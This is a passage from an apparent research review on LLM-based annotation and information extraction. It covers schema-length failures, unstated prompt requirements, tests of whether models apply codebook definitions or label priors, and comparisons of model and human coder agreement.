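Few of these failures concern what a field means. Of the 103 invalid outputs, 41 were empty and 31 had a stray comma that a simple program could remove. When Ferguson and colleagues tried the providers' structured output modes, which force the answer to match the schema, the share of valid outputs fell from 51% to 37%, partly because the providers rejected some schemas as too complex. Another benchmark with the same name, *ExtractBench* (2026), also found that rejection was a common problem. Seven of its systems scored below 50 on large schemas,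 mostly because they returned nothing.

Most of these limits are practical, and later models may well remove them. For now, they are a good reason to split a large schema across several prompts, even when all the instructions would fit in one.

### What happens to a rule left out

If long lists of rules cause trouble, a prompt's author might leave out whatever the model does without being told. As described earlier, Yang and colleagues found that models met 41.1% of unstated requirements almost every time. The share was 70.7% for format requirements and 65.2% for requirements taken from developers' own prompts, so developers had written many instructions for things the models would have done anyway.

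Conditional requirements were much harder to guess, at 22.9%. The checker also counted a requirement as met whenever it didn't apply to the input, so a model could get credit for a rule about visas on every question about domestic travel. The chance that a model supplies an unstated rule for an edge case is therefore probably lower than 22.9%.

A model's default behavior also changes between versions. Yang and colleagues ran the same prompts on three versions of GPT-4o and three of Llama 3 70B. Most updates left compliance unchanged or improved it, but compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. When the prompt didn't ask for skimmable product descriptions, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely to write them than the May version.

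Changing the rest of the prompt had a similar effect. Compliance with a requirement varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt when the requirement was unstated. After Yang and colleagues removed every requirement that conflicted with another, this variation almost vanished for stated requirements, but most of it remained for unstated ones.

For extraction, a change in how a model interprets a prompt could be worse than a steady error. Suppose a prompt doesn't mention pronouns, and a model marks "She" as a person in the first half of a corpus. If the provider then updates the model and the new version skips pronouns, the number of marked person mentions will fall halfway through the corpus, and a researcher could easily mistake that for a change in the texts.

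### Choosing which rules to state

Yang and colleagues tried to automate the choice. Their Bayesian optimizer treats each requirement as a switch, on if the prompt states it and off if not. For n requirements, a setting is a string r of n zeros and ones, and the optimizer looks for

r* = argmax f(r)

where f(r) is the average compliance with all the requirements, including the ones that the prompt leaves out. Nineteen switches allow more than half a million settings. The optimizer tests only a few, using the results so far to choose which to try next.

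The method raised average compliance by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by 41% to 45%, starting from prompts with 19 requirements for Llama 3.3 70B. It dropped 77% of the format requirements, which fits the finding that models tend to meet those by default. Compliance rose from 83.5% to 92.2% for product descriptions, but only from 80.3% to 81.0% for travel advice.

A second optimizer, COPRO-R, rewrites the prompt using the checks on individual requirements as feedback. It mostly regrouped and merged requirements, and gained 5.8%. The ordinary version, COPRO, which gets only a general score from 1 to 10, helped on two tasks and did slightly worse on the third. Some of COPRO-R's advantage came from its larger budget. When Yang and colleagues gave COPRO the same budget on the code task, it was only 0.2% behind.

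These results are in tension with the ones about updates, because the Bayesian optimizer shortens prompts by relying on the model's defaults, which an update is most likely to change. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend checking the full list of requirements after every change of model, including those the prompt no longer states.

The optimizers may also drop rules that rarely apply, because they learned from 30 inputs per task. A rule that applies to one input in a hundred has about a 74% chance (0.99^30) of applying to none of them. The checker counts a rule as met when it doesn't apply, so removing such a rule from the prompt wouldn't lower the score. An author who wants to keep rare rules needs to add examples where they apply.

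Liu and colleagues give a more general account of the trade-off. They write the value of a set of instructions S as

R(S) = Σ wᵢ qᵢ(S) − κ C(S)

Here wᵢ is the value of instruction i if the model always follows it, accounting for how often it applies, and qᵢ(S) is the probability that the model follows it when given the whole set S. C(S) is the length of the set in tokens, and κ is the price of a token. The assumption is that adding an instruction never makes the model more likely to follow the others. An instruction can therefore be worth including on its own but do harm when added to a long list. This is especially likely for a rule about a rare edge case, because its wᵢ is small and it takes up space in the prompt for every document.

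The assumption is doubtful for extraction, where rules often help to define one another. A description of Membership can make the description of Employment easier to apply by showing where one type ends and the other begins. This also limits the benefit of giving each type its own prompt, as Gao and colleagues did. Separate prompts keep each list of rules short, but the model may then label Trent Lott's link to his party as Employment under one prompt and as Membership under another. The instruction to choose Membership when in doubt works only if the model has both types to choose from.

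## Do models apply the definitions they are given?

A model can give the right answer without applying the definition in its prompt. In most prompts, a label's name, its definition and any examples all point to the same answer. When a model labels a report of a street march as a protest, it may have applied the codebook's definition, copied the label from a similar example, or relied on what it learned about the word "protest" in training. Accuracy can't show which of these happened, because the answer is right in all three cases.

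A model's label prior is what it associates with a category's name before it reads the supplied definition. The prior does no harm when the definition matches ordinary usage, but projects often define the same word differently. Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, note that the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, counts rallies supporting a person or issue as protests, while CAMEO, a scheme for coding political events, excludes them from its protest class. A model that relied on the word alone would treat a rally for a candidate the same way under both definitions, and would be wrong under one of them.

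Halterman and Keith read through the answers of Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, and found signs that it did not always apply the definitions it was given. It labelled a manifesto sentence about education funding "WELFARE_POSITIVE (or EDUCATION_POSITIVE)", although the codebook's entry for welfare excludes education. It also chose RALLY for a news article with the word "rally" in its first sentence, although the definition of DEMONSTRATION clearly fitted.

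Many individual answers can also change while accuracy stays nearly the same. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, reversed the order of a codebook's entries without changing their wording. On average, four small models changed 21.2% of their answers, but accuracy only rose from 61.9% to 62.5%.

To find out whether a model is following the name, the definition or the demonstrations, researchers have to make them disagree. Nearly all studies that do this use classification, where each text gets one label and it is easy to see which source the answer matches.

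### Attaching each definition to a different label

The most direct test is an audit by Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*. They keep every codebook entry as it is, including its clarifications and examples, but attach it to a different label. Here is how that could look with three labels from BFRS, the dataset of political violence in Pakistan, with the definitions shortened:

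| Definition | Usual label | Label in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| An attempt to kill a specific person | ASSASSINATION | RIOT |
| A violent clash between sizeable groups | RIOT | ATTACK_ON_STATE |
| An attack on Pakistan by another state's forces | ATTACK_ON_STATE | ASSASSINATION |

Suppose a report describes gunmen shooting a judge outside his home, and human coders labeled it ASSASSINATION. The altered codebook gives the definition that fits this report to RIOT, so a model that applies the definitions should answer RIOT. If it answers ASSASSINATION, it has kept the original label. ATTACK_ON_STATE matches neither, and Mishra and colleagues count it as "other". Any answer that isn't one of the labels is invalid.

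The audit attaches each definition dⱼ, which usually belongs to label ℓⱼ, to a different label ℓ_π(j), where π is a rearrangement with π(j) ≠ j for every j. A single answer therefore can never match both the usual mapping and the rearranged one.

Mishra and colleagues ran Mistral-7B on 1,000 texts from each of three datasets, using ten rearrangements. CCC contains the Crowd Counting Consortium's protest reports, and Manifesto contains sentences from party platforms. The last column of the table shows how often a uniformly random guess would match the definition.

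| Dataset | Labels | Followed definition | Kept original label | Other | Invalid | Random guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC | 8 | 10.75% | 55.80% | 32.35% | 1.10% | 12.5% |
| BFRS | 12 | 12.87% | 20.93% | 65.34% | 0.86% | 8.3% |
| Manifesto | 49 | 3.24% | 30.25% | 57.94% | 8.57% | 2.0% |

On all three datasets, Mistral-7B kept the original label more often than it followed the definition. It followed the definition at about the rate expected from random guessing.

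The altered definitions did change Mistral-7B's answers, but seldom to the ones they called for. With only the label names in the prompt, its weighted F1 on BFRS (the average over labels, weighted by how common each one is) was 0.44, so if the altered definitions had made no difference, it should have kept the original label for roughly 40% of the texts. It did so for 21%, and gave a label that matched neither mapping for 65%.

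Larger models did somewhat better, but not consistently. On 200 BFRS texts with one rearrangement, Llama-3.3-70B followed the definition 24.5% of the time, compared with 6% for Mistral-7B, but it also kept the original label more often (45% against 15.5%). It never followed the definition on the manifestos. On CCC, the much smaller Llama-3-8B followed 28% of the definitions, slightly more than the 70B model.

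Mishra and colleagues also fine-tuned Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, training them further on texts with human labels. This raised their scores under the ordinary codebook on every dataset. In the audit, fine-tuning made them keep the original label more often, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. Agreement with the definitions fell for both models on CCC, and rose reliably only for Llama on the manifestos, by about 2 points.

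That result is unsurprising because the training data always paired each kind of text with its usual label, so a model could do well by learning the pairing without using the definition. A higher score after fine-tuning is therefore not evidence that a model has become better at applying a codebook.

### When the name carries no information

Another way to weaken the label prior is to replace the label names with codes such as LABEL_1 and keep the definitions unchanged. A model then can't rely on a familiar word, and the prompt doesn't contradict itself.

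He and colleagues tried this with a form of relation classification, using Gemma 2, Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama 3.1 models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model received a news text with two marked actors and had to choose one of 15 labels for what the first did to the second. The distinctions between labels are subtle. If an activist announces a hunger strike against the security forces, the label is THREATEN. Carrying out the strike is PROTEST, and ending it after negotiations is YIELD.

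With coded names and short definitions, the four models averaged a weighted F1 of 0.57. Their accuracy with the real names was 61%, so removing the names hurt performance fairly little. A prompt with one demonstration per label but no full definitions scored only 0.15 without the real names. When the models had to reason step by step before answering, they scored 0.63 with coded names, compared with an accuracy of 64% with real ones.

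These models could therefore use definitions quite well. But when He and colleagues attached the definitions to the wrong names, the score fell to between 0.06 and 0.19, even with step-by-step reasoning. For example, the altered codebook gave the definition of a threat the name AID, but the model still answered THREATEN for a sentence reporting that North Korea had threatened to shell a Christmas tree.

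The swapped scores probably understate how well models apply the definitions they are given. He and colleagues renamed the codebook entries but left the original names in the output examples and in the general instructions, which still contained rules such as "protest to request" = PROTEST. The prompt therefore contradicted itself, and He and colleagues accept that their test can't isolate the effect of familiar names. The coded-name scores have a milder version of the same problem, because some definitions still mentioned other labels by their old names.

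Halterman and Keith ran both tests on BFRS with Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models did worse when label names were replaced with codes and when they were swapped. The same models had passed a simpler check, naming the label for a definition copied word for word from the codebook. They could find the definition in the prompt but didn't reliably apply it to a new text. Anonymous labels can also help diagnose a codebook, which is how Tai and Li use them.

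### Demonstrations that contradict the definitions

Demonstrations often have a stronger effect than definitions. Mishra and colleagues gave models the labelled training texts most similar to each new text. On the BFRS test set, Mistral-7B's weighted F1 was 0.55 with the codebook alone and 0.77 with 20 of these demonstrations. But a simple vote among the labels of the same 20 texts, without a language model, scored 0.76. Most of the improvement came from having similar texts with known labels and required no better use of the definitions.

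In one prompt, Mistral-7B had to classify a sentence about the Welsh party Plaid Cymru's belief that everyone should benefit as the economy improves. It answered ECONOMIC_GROWTH_POSITIVE, the label of the most similar demonstration. The human label was MARKET_REGULATION, which only one of the eight demonstrations had.

Mishra and colleagues tested how far models follow the labels on demonstrations by swapping two labels and leaving the texts unchanged. On BFRS, demonstrations that described assassinations were labelled TERRORISM, and vice versa. On CCC they swapped PROTEST and RALLY, and on the manifestos they swapped support for welfare and support for the environment. The table covers the test texts that a model had given one of the two labels before the swap, and shows how many moved to the other.

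| Model and prompt | Manifesto | CCC | BFRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, demonstrations only | 45% | 64% | 70% |
| Mistral-7B, with the original codebook | 26% | 44% | 65% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, demonstrations only | 71% | 69% | 89% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, with the original codebook | 9% | 20% | 79% |

The larger model followed the exchanged labels more readily without the codebook in the prompt. With the codebook, it resisted them well on two datasets but badly on BFRS. One likely reason is that the BFRS demonstrations share a label more often. On average, the most common label covers 76% of them, compared with 53% for the manifestos. The codebook also adds the list of label names, so the resistance can't be attributed to the definitions alone.

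Demonstrations can also help a model adopt an unfamiliar mapping. When Mishra and colleagues moved every definition to a new label but left the demonstrations with their old ones, Mistral-7B scored between 0.02 and 0.03 against the new mapping. It scored between 0.49 and 0.70 after they relabelled the demonstrations to match. Much of this improvement may be copying, since a vote among demonstrations does nearly as well as the model in the ordinary case. Either way, if someone revises a definition but leaves old demonstrations in the prompt, the model may keep using the old definition.

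Another control shows that the label names themselves influence the models. Mishra and colleagues swapped the definitions of two labels, kept the demonstrations on the original mapping, and then replaced the familiar names with neutral ones. On CCC, Mistral-7B's score against the definitions rose from 0.22 to 0.48, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 0.28 to 0.45. On BFRS, the neutral names added only about 0.03 for either model. "Protest" and "rally" are everyday words that often appear in the articles, which may be why they are harder to override.

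### Would a person follow a swapped codebook?

A codebook that defines RIOT as an attempt to kill a specific person looks like a mistake. A human coder would probably ask about it or, if that wasn't possible, might assume the entries had been mixed up and keep using RIOT for riots. A model that keeps using RIOT for riots might be making the same sensible correction. None of these studies gave swapped codebooks to people, so there is no human score for comparison.

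In one task from *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025), models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. GPT-4 declined to answer when it was given badly wrong definitions, such as defining "contradiction" as a case where the second sentence must be true if the first is. LLaMA-3, Phi-3 and Mistral-7B answered anyway.

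Like Mishra and colleagues, they also moved correct definitions between labels. They measured the results with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On the same task, GPT-4 scored 0.83 with the definitions in place and averaged 0.74 over the other arrangements. On a task about mental-health posts, its score fell from 0.35 to 0.17.

How to interpret this result depends on whether Mohammadi and colleagues scored answers against the original labels or the rearranged ones, which their paper leaves unclear. They seem to have used the original labels, because in their opening example they call LLaMA-3's answer a misclassification when it follows a moved definition. In that case, if GPT-4 had followed every moved definition, it would have matched the original labels only about 20% of the time, because three of the five rearrangements leave one label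 in place and two leave none. Its score of 0.74 would mean that it mostly kept the usual meanings. Mohammadi and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the drop, that models generally give priority to the definitions in the prompt. The halved score on mental-health posts fits their view better, and suggests that definitions matter more where a model's prior understanding of the labels is weaker.

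Moving every definition at once is also an extreme test. When Mishra and colleagues exchanged only the definitions of ASSASSINATION and TERRORISM and gave no demonstrations, Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.56 against the altered BFRS codebook and 0.70 against the ordinary one. About half the texts have one of those two labels, so the model probably followed the exchanged definitions for a good share of those texts. Mistral-7B's score fell from 0.55 to 0.25.

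The misprint objection therefore has some force, but it can't explain every error. Mistral-7B labeled the education sentence as welfare even though the codebook made sense and one of its exclusions ruled out that label.

### Moving the boundary instead of the name

A deeper limit, which Mishra and colleagues acknowledge, is that the swap tests exchange category names but keep the categories' meanings, so they don't show whether a model can adopt a new boundary for a category. People who write extraction guidelines usually want a small change to a category's ordinary meaning rather than an unrelated one like "riot" for assassination. For example, they may want "disease" to exclude the word "syndrome" on its own.

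Halterman and Keith tested whether models apply an exclusion by adding a note to a codebook entry that the category doesn't apply if the document discusses an elephant. They also added the sentence "And we also support elephants" to documents. A model should reject the label when both the note and the sentence are present, and otherwise answer as usual. They counted a case as passed only if the model was right in all four combinations, and both Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B did poorly. But the test is demanding, because a document that a model normally mislabels can't pass, and these models scored between 0.53 and 0.57 on BFRS before these changes.

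*On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) provides a more natural version, using datasets of toxic and hateful comments. Definitions of toxicity and hate speech vary between such datasets. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (2026), a summary for general readers, Casanova and colleagues give the example of "you are awful at this", which might count as toxic in an online game but not as hate speech under a definition that requires an attack on a protected group.

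Nine models were given definitions borrowed from other datasets, and their labels clearly shifted in the expected direction. None of the definitions would be mistaken for a misprint. Two narrow definitions of hate speech led the models to mark too few comments, by 7 and 12 percentage points, and a broad definition from gaming led them to mark too many, by 13 points.

Casanova and colleagues asked the models for a confidence rating from 0 to 100 with each answer. The average stayed between 85 and 91 whether or not the definition belonged to the dataset. That seems reasonable, since a model has no information about which definition the researcher intended, but it means that confidence ratings can't be used to detect when someone has pasted in the wrong one.

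A model could mark fewer comments under a narrow definition just by becoming more reluctant to mark any comment, without checking whether each one attacks a protected group. A shift in the overall rate is therefore limited evidence that the model applied the definition. Average accuracy was 82.0% with each dataset's own definition and ranged from 76.4% to 82.6% with the borrowed ones. The best score came from a borrowed definition of hate speech, so the datasets' own definitions may not describe their labels very well.

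### How many errors does a better prompt correct?

Casanova and colleagues also measured how often a fuller prompt repairs a mistake. Each model first labelled 1,000 comments from each of five datasets with only the name of the task, and then did so again with definitions, examples or both. They define the rescue rate as

rescue rate = P(correct with the fuller prompt | wrong with the name alone)

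Overall, 34.8% of the errors were corrected. The rate ranged from 27.8% for Qwen-2.5-72B to 44.2% for Mistral-Small-24B, with GPT-4o-mini at 35.7% and DeepSeek-V3 at 38.1%. Larger models weren't consistently easier to correct.

The overall figure appears to pool some of the borrowed definitions with the correct ones, which would make it a poor measure of what a better prompt can do. But other numbers in the paper allow a rough estimate for the correct definition alone. Adding it changed 11.3% of answers and raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0%. There were only two possible answers, so every change either corrected an error or created one:

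corrected − created = 1.7

corrected + created = 11.3

The definition therefore corrected about 6.5 answers in every 100 and made about 4.8 correct ones wrong. Since 19.7 in every 100 were initially wrong, it corrected 33% of the errors (6.5 / 19.7), which is close to the pooled figure.

The correct answers that became wrong matter as much as the low share of errors that were corrected. In a task with two possible answers, tossing a coin would correct half of the errors but also make half of the correct answers wrong. Here, giving the model the right definition did almost as much harm as good, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it only needed clearer instructions.

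Errors made with high confidence were the hardest to correct. More detailed prompts corrected 51.8% of errors made with confidence between 60 and 70, but only 20.8% of those made with confidence above 90. In a separate test, Casanova and colleagues supplied examples, then the definition, then an explicit request to reconsider, each in its own turn. This corrected 18.7% of all errors and 8.5% of the high-confidence ones.

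Label priors may partly explain why models do not always apply the definitions they are given. Casanova and colleagues asked each model to describe in its own words what makes a comment toxic, and used text-similarity software to compare the answer with each dataset's definition. Models whose descriptions were closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 after allowing for differences between datasets. Being better at reproducing a dataset's texts from memory was not linked to higher accuracy in this way. This is only a correlation, but it is what one would expect if models partly apply their own concept of toxicity.

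Some of the persistent errors, however, probably come from the reference labels. People disagree about toxicity, so a model can apply the definition well and still be marked wrong when a comment's label is doubtful. Labels with sharper criteria might give a higher rescue rate. On two other tasks, detecting irony and telling subjective sentences from objective ones, the rescue rate with examples in the prompt was 45%.

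### Newer models and extraction

None of these five studies includes a frontier model from 2026. The study by He and colleagues used models of up to 9 billion parameters, Halterman and Keith used models of up to 12 billion, and the largest model in the audit by Mishra and colleagues has 70 billion. The only proprietary models are GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini. The figure of 3.24% on the manifestos comes from Mistral-7B, an old, small model, so it is not a reliable estimate of the rate at which language models in general follow definitions.

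Newer models would very likely do better. In the study by He and colleagues, reasoning before answering almost eliminated the drop in performance caused by coded names, and current models reason much more. Claude Sonnet 5.5 also followed most of the relevant instructions when Liu and colleagues kept the list short. It is unclear whether newer models would also do better when a definition conflicts with a familiar name, since the only test of reasoning on swapped names gave a score of 0.15.

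There is even less evidence for extraction. He and colleagues ran their tests on 253 sentences from two event-extraction datasets, ACE and WikiEvents, but only as a choice between Cooperation and Conflict. Short definitions again worked well with coded names, and every method scored low with swapped names. Casanova and colleagues warn that models may fail in different ways when marking spans than when choosing labels. A model that extracts diseases has to decide whether to mark anything, so a label prior could make it miss a mention or give it the wrong type.

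Some entity types have names that reveal less than others about what they cover. In the definitions collected by *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition* (2026), the MISC type in the CoNLL2003 news dataset includes nationalities, languages, wars and titles of works. A model can't infer this from the name, so it has to use the definition or guess. The name PER is more likely to mislead, because it looks obvious but the type also includes animals and fictional characters. The studies with coded names suggest that models will handle MISC better than its name would lead one to expect, and that their mistakes with PER will cluster where the definition differs from the everyday meaning of "person".

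Some extraction systems are designed to reduce the influence of entity type names. *Just Pass Twice* (2026) represents each type by a numerical encoding of its written definition, which can include boundary cases, and compares the words of the text with that encoding. The type names still appear in the prompt beside the definitions, so the model's existing associations with those names could still have some effect.

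The opposite rules on pronouns in ACE05 and CoNLL03 allow a fairer test than swapped names. A researcher could give a model the same sentences twice, under the same name PERSON, once with each dataset's rule. Both rules are sensible, so neither looks like a misprint, and the only change is whether pronouns count. A model that applies the definitions would mark the pronouns under ACE05's rule and leave them out under CoNLL03's.

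## Do models and people read the same instructions differently?

One common explanation for why a model's answers differ from the reference labels is that models consistently handle certain kinds of case differently from people. Another is that some texts and rules are hard for everyone, so models and people have trouble with the same cases. A model that always leaves out pronouns will bias any count of person mentions, however many documents it reads. But if people disagree about the same sentences, replacing the model with a human team won't help much, and whoever wrote the rules should examine them instead.

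Most of the evidence that models differ systematically from people comes from span marking, while most of the evidence that both have difficulty with the same cases comes from classification. This is probably one reason researchers reach such different conclusions.

### Four kinds of discrepancy

Kim and colleagues check for their four kinds of error in a fixed order: label mismatches, boundary mismatches, missed items and extra items. An answer with both the wrong label and the wrong boundaries therefore counts only as a label mismatch.

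A typical mismatch between GPT-5 and the annotators involves the labels Modifier and SpecificDisease in NCBI Disease. A disease name gets the label Modifier when it describes another noun, as "ALPS" (an immune disorder) does in "ALPS phenotype", and SpecificDisease when it stands for the disease itself. In the ten abstracts used to refine the guidelines, GPT-5 chose Modifier at least five times where the annotators had chosen SpecificDisease.

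*Semantic Span Annotation* (Goyal, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) includes a clinical-trial abstract with both boundary mismatches and missed items. The prompt gave GPT-OSS-120B a list of labels without definitions. For the number of participants, the annotators marked only the figures "7" and "8", while the model marked one span from "7 with autism" to the end of the second diagnosis. That span also covers the two diagnoses, which have their own label, so this one span could produce two boundary mismatches and two label mismatches.

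The model also missed "children" and "Young children", which the annotators had marked as ages. It marked "pervasive developmental disorder" in the title but not in the next sentence. Both omissions may come from incomplete instructions. The label P-Age doesn't make clear whether "children" counts as an age, and the prompt didn't require the model to mark repeated mentions. The NCBI Disease guidelines have an explicit rule about repeats, presumably because human annotators were also unsure whether to mark them.

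A model can mark many more items than people do under the same guidelines. In *Universal NER v2*, Blevins, Mayhew and colleagues (2026) gave three models the guidelines that human volunteers had used to mark people, organisations and locations. In one set of English sentences, the volunteers marked 682 entities and GPT-5 Mini marked 1,262. Even if the model had found all 682, its F1 score could not have exceeded 0.70. Blevins and colleagues suspect that many of the extra items were generic references to organisations rather than names.

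Relations and events add another source of error, because the parts of a record must also belong together. In *Enhancing Information Extraction with Large Language Models*, Alva Principe, Chiarini and Viviani had models list the properties for sale in Italian auction notices. Each record has five fields: the lot, three cadastral numbers (sheet, parcel and subunit) and whether the property is land or a building. A record is correct only if every field is right, so one label mismatch makes the whole record count as both an extra item and a missed one.

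Most errors with the first prompt came from confusing land with buildings. A revised prompt explained how to infer the type when a notice didn't state it. It included the rule that anything with a subunit number must be a building, a fact about the Italian land registry that the researchers knew but hadn't written down. With the revised prompt, precision rose by 0.12 and recall by 0.16 for Claude 3 Haiku, an old and small model.

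### Which differences recur across models?

Models often miss items, but not in every setting. With the full guidelines in the prompt, the three reasoning models that Kim and colleagues tested all had lower recall than precision on NCBI Disease, so they returned fewer mentions than the annotators had marked. Recall was 0.68 against a precision of 0.78 for GPT-5, 0.57 against 0.69 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.45 against 0.72 for DeepSeek.

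Goyal and colleagues tested eight models on five datasets and also name omission as the main failure. Their evidence is that scores rose by less than three points on average when they allowed small errors in span boundaries. But for any span shorter than 100 characters, they allowed an error of only one character at each end. "Cancer" would still be wrong for "breast cancer", as would the long span that began at "7 with autism". The small gain mainly shows that models rarely miss a boundary by a single character. Omission may well be the main failure, but this comparison can't establish it.

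Blevins and colleagues found that whether models mark more or fewer entities than people depends on the language. On datasets that contain the same sentences in different languages, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite typically marked 30% to 90% more entities than people did. On Hebrew and Korean, however, those two models and Claude Sonnet 4 all marked 30% to 60% fewer, so a general reluctance to mark entities can't explain both results.

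The models also tended to miss particular rules in the Universal NER guidelines. One rule counts geopolitical entities as organisations, although most people would call France a location. Another distinguishes nationalities from locations. Blevins and colleagues give no counts for these errors, but the errors look like the effect of label priors in a real extraction task.

People also find it hard to tell locations from organisations, though. "The White House" is an organisation when it announces a policy and a location when it hosts a meeting, and the context doesn't always make clear which is meant. On the Korean test sentences, the human annotators' agreement with one another, measured by F1, was 0.945 for people, 0.613 for locations and 0.443 for organisations. Models also did best on people, but their overall agreement with the annotators was lower. The annotators averaged 0.741 with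 one another, and the best model, Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 0.497 with them.

*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (Almaghout, Federmann and Gao, 2026) compared four models with three independent rounds of human annotation in marking translation errors. The task involves choosing spans and labels, though it isn't extraction. For mistranslations, the F1 score between human rounds was 0.37, and the models came close, at 0.32 to 0.37. For punctuation errors, people reached 0.28 and no model exceeded 0.06. For minor errors, people reached 0.33 and the models 0.12 to 0.17. Each model came from a different developer, so one company's training is unlikely to explain the gaps.

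Almaghout and colleagues also found a case that shared difficulty can't explain. In another of their datasets, the instructions required a score of zero for any translation in the wrong language or variety. About 60% of the translations into Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic. People gave those translations zero, and their scores agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha above 0.90 for every kind of text. The models had the same rule in their prompt but gave the translations high scores because they were otherwise accurate. Alpha between models and people was negative, meaning they agreed less than chance would predict.

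Almaghout and colleagues conclude that the models can't reliably tell the two varieties apart. The models may instead have recognised the variety but given more weight to accuracy than to the rule. Asking each model to name the variety would help distinguish these explanations. Either way, the models consistently got wrong a kind of case that the instructions settled and that people found easy.

However, a model can disagree with human annotators without making more mistakes than they do. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) compared models with skilled human annotators on three tasks, including marking propaganda techniques. Agreement was moderate, but the models made errors at a similar rate to skilled crowdworkers.

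### Fourteen studies with the same codebooks

Nakamura and colleagues argue that models and people find the same things difficult. They took 13 articles from leading political science journals and added a study of when governments present climate change as a security threat, a specialised concept they expected models to find hard. From each study they drew 100 texts and one yes-or-no question, such as whether a message attacks an opponent. The 13 models ranged from Mistral 7B, released in 2024, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026. The three researchers served as the human coders. They used the same codebooks as the models and didn't discuss difficult cases.

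The tasks varied greatly in difficulty. Alpha among the three people was 0.87 for negative campaigning and slightly below zero for emotive rhetoric. Nakamura and colleagues therefore split the tasks into two groups of seven, based on whether human alpha was above 0.4.

| | More reliable tasks | Less reliable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha among people | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| Alpha between people and each model except Mistral 7B | 0.47 to 0.64 | 0.29 to 0.44 |
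| Share of texts that split the people | 19% | 37% |
| Disagreement among models where people agreed | 0.075 | 0.085 |
| Disagreement among models where people split | 0.250 | 0.239 |

The last two rows use Gini impurity. If p is the share of the 13 models that answer yes, then

Gini = 2p(1 − p)

This measure is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they divide evenly. One dissenting model out of 13 gives 0.14, and two give 0.26. On the texts that split the people, the models' average disagreement was therefore about the same as in an 11 to 2 vote.

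One of the contested texts is a speech about the Maldives that describes climate change as threatening "the very survival of our people". Under the codebook, the answer is yes if a text describes climate change as a matter of security, conflict or instability. The codebook lists existential harm without a reference to security institutions as "tricky/borderline" but doesn't specify an answer. Either answer is therefore allowed, and even a careful person or model can only guess which one the codebook's author wanted.

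If unclear rules cause disagreement, clearer rules should reduce it. Nakamura and colleagues tested this on one task, which concerned advice to American leaders during Cold War crises and asked whether a text was about the adversary's domestic politics. They wrote clearer definitions, more explicit inclusion and exclusion rules, and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the people, measured by alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most of the recent models also agreed more with the people, and several reached 0.54 to 0.64. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B did worse with the longer instructions.

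The human improvement may be inflated, because the people who wrote the new rules then applied them to texts they had already coded. They may also have shared an understanding that the rules didn't fully convey. The models had only the written rules, so their improvement is better evidence that the new wording helped.

In two further checks that support the main result, specialists in climate security and development finance coded 20 texts each from their own field. They agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where the models largely agreed, but only 60% of the time where the models were divided, so expertise evidently didn't remove the ambiguity.

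The other check used codebooks from three more projects, including the BFRS codebook on political violence. Given the same instructions, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 agreed more closely with the original BFRS labels (alpha of 0.64 and 0.67) than the three researchers did (0.46 on average), although the models may have seen parts of this public dataset in training.

### What equal agreement can hide

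These results are good evidence that current models get about as much from a codebook as an educated person who reads it without training, but weaker evidence that models apply a project's conventions as its own team would. Nakamura and colleagues deliberately gave their coders no training, pilot round or chance to reconcile answers, because these would have given the people information that the models lacked. They acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. Agreement dropped sharply when outsiders worked from the released text of Tom Hunter's codebook, which suggests that the difference could be large.

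This difference in benchmark explains part of the dispute. Kim and colleagues score a model against labels from annotators who had worked out their conventions together. A newcomer with only the guidelines would probably lose points too. So a model can read the instructions much as a newcomer would and still label differently from the people who wrote them.

The codebooks may also have favoured the models slightly. Few of the original codebooks were public, so Nakamura and colleagues reconstructed them from the articles with the help of GPT-5.5, one of the models they tested. They checked the wording against the articles, and the results for capable models also held with the codebooks from the three further projects.

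A bigger problem is that an agreement rate doesn't show whether the disagreements have anything in common. Suppose two people label person mentions in the same 100 sentences, and each makes careless mistakes in five different sentences. They disagree on ten. A model makes no careless mistakes but always leaves out pronouns, which matter in five other sentences, so it also disagrees with each person on ten. All three pairs agree 90% of the time. But the model's omissions all lower the total count of person mentions, while the people's mistakes may cancel out.

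Nakamura and colleagues' figures are compatible with differences of this kind. On the more reliable tasks, the average model matched a human coder about 89% of the time when the other two coders agreed, and 66% when they didn't. After allowing for cases in which that coder disagreed with the other two, this implies that the average model contradicted all three coders on roughly 7% of the 565 texts on which they were unanimous, or about 37 texts. It contradicted the majority on 34% of the 135 texts on which the coders disagreed, or about 46.

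Models were therefore much more likely to disagree with the majority on texts that had divided people, but almost half of the average model's disagreements were on texts where people had been unanimous. This is a rough calculation from rounded averages, and weak models such as Mistral 7B raise the total. On some of the 37 texts, the three people may also have agreed by chance. But if these disagreements were mostly of one kind, they would be evidence that models read the instructions differently from people, which the overall agreement rate doesn't show.

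Yes-or-no questions also give models and people few ways to differ, because a coder only chooses between two answers about a text that someone else has selected. An annotator who marks diseases has to decide where to look, where each span begins and ends, and which type it has. The Egyptian Arabic result shows that models and people can be similar overall and still differ on a particular rule, and extraction guidelines contain many specific rules.

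### What would a fair test of extraction look like?

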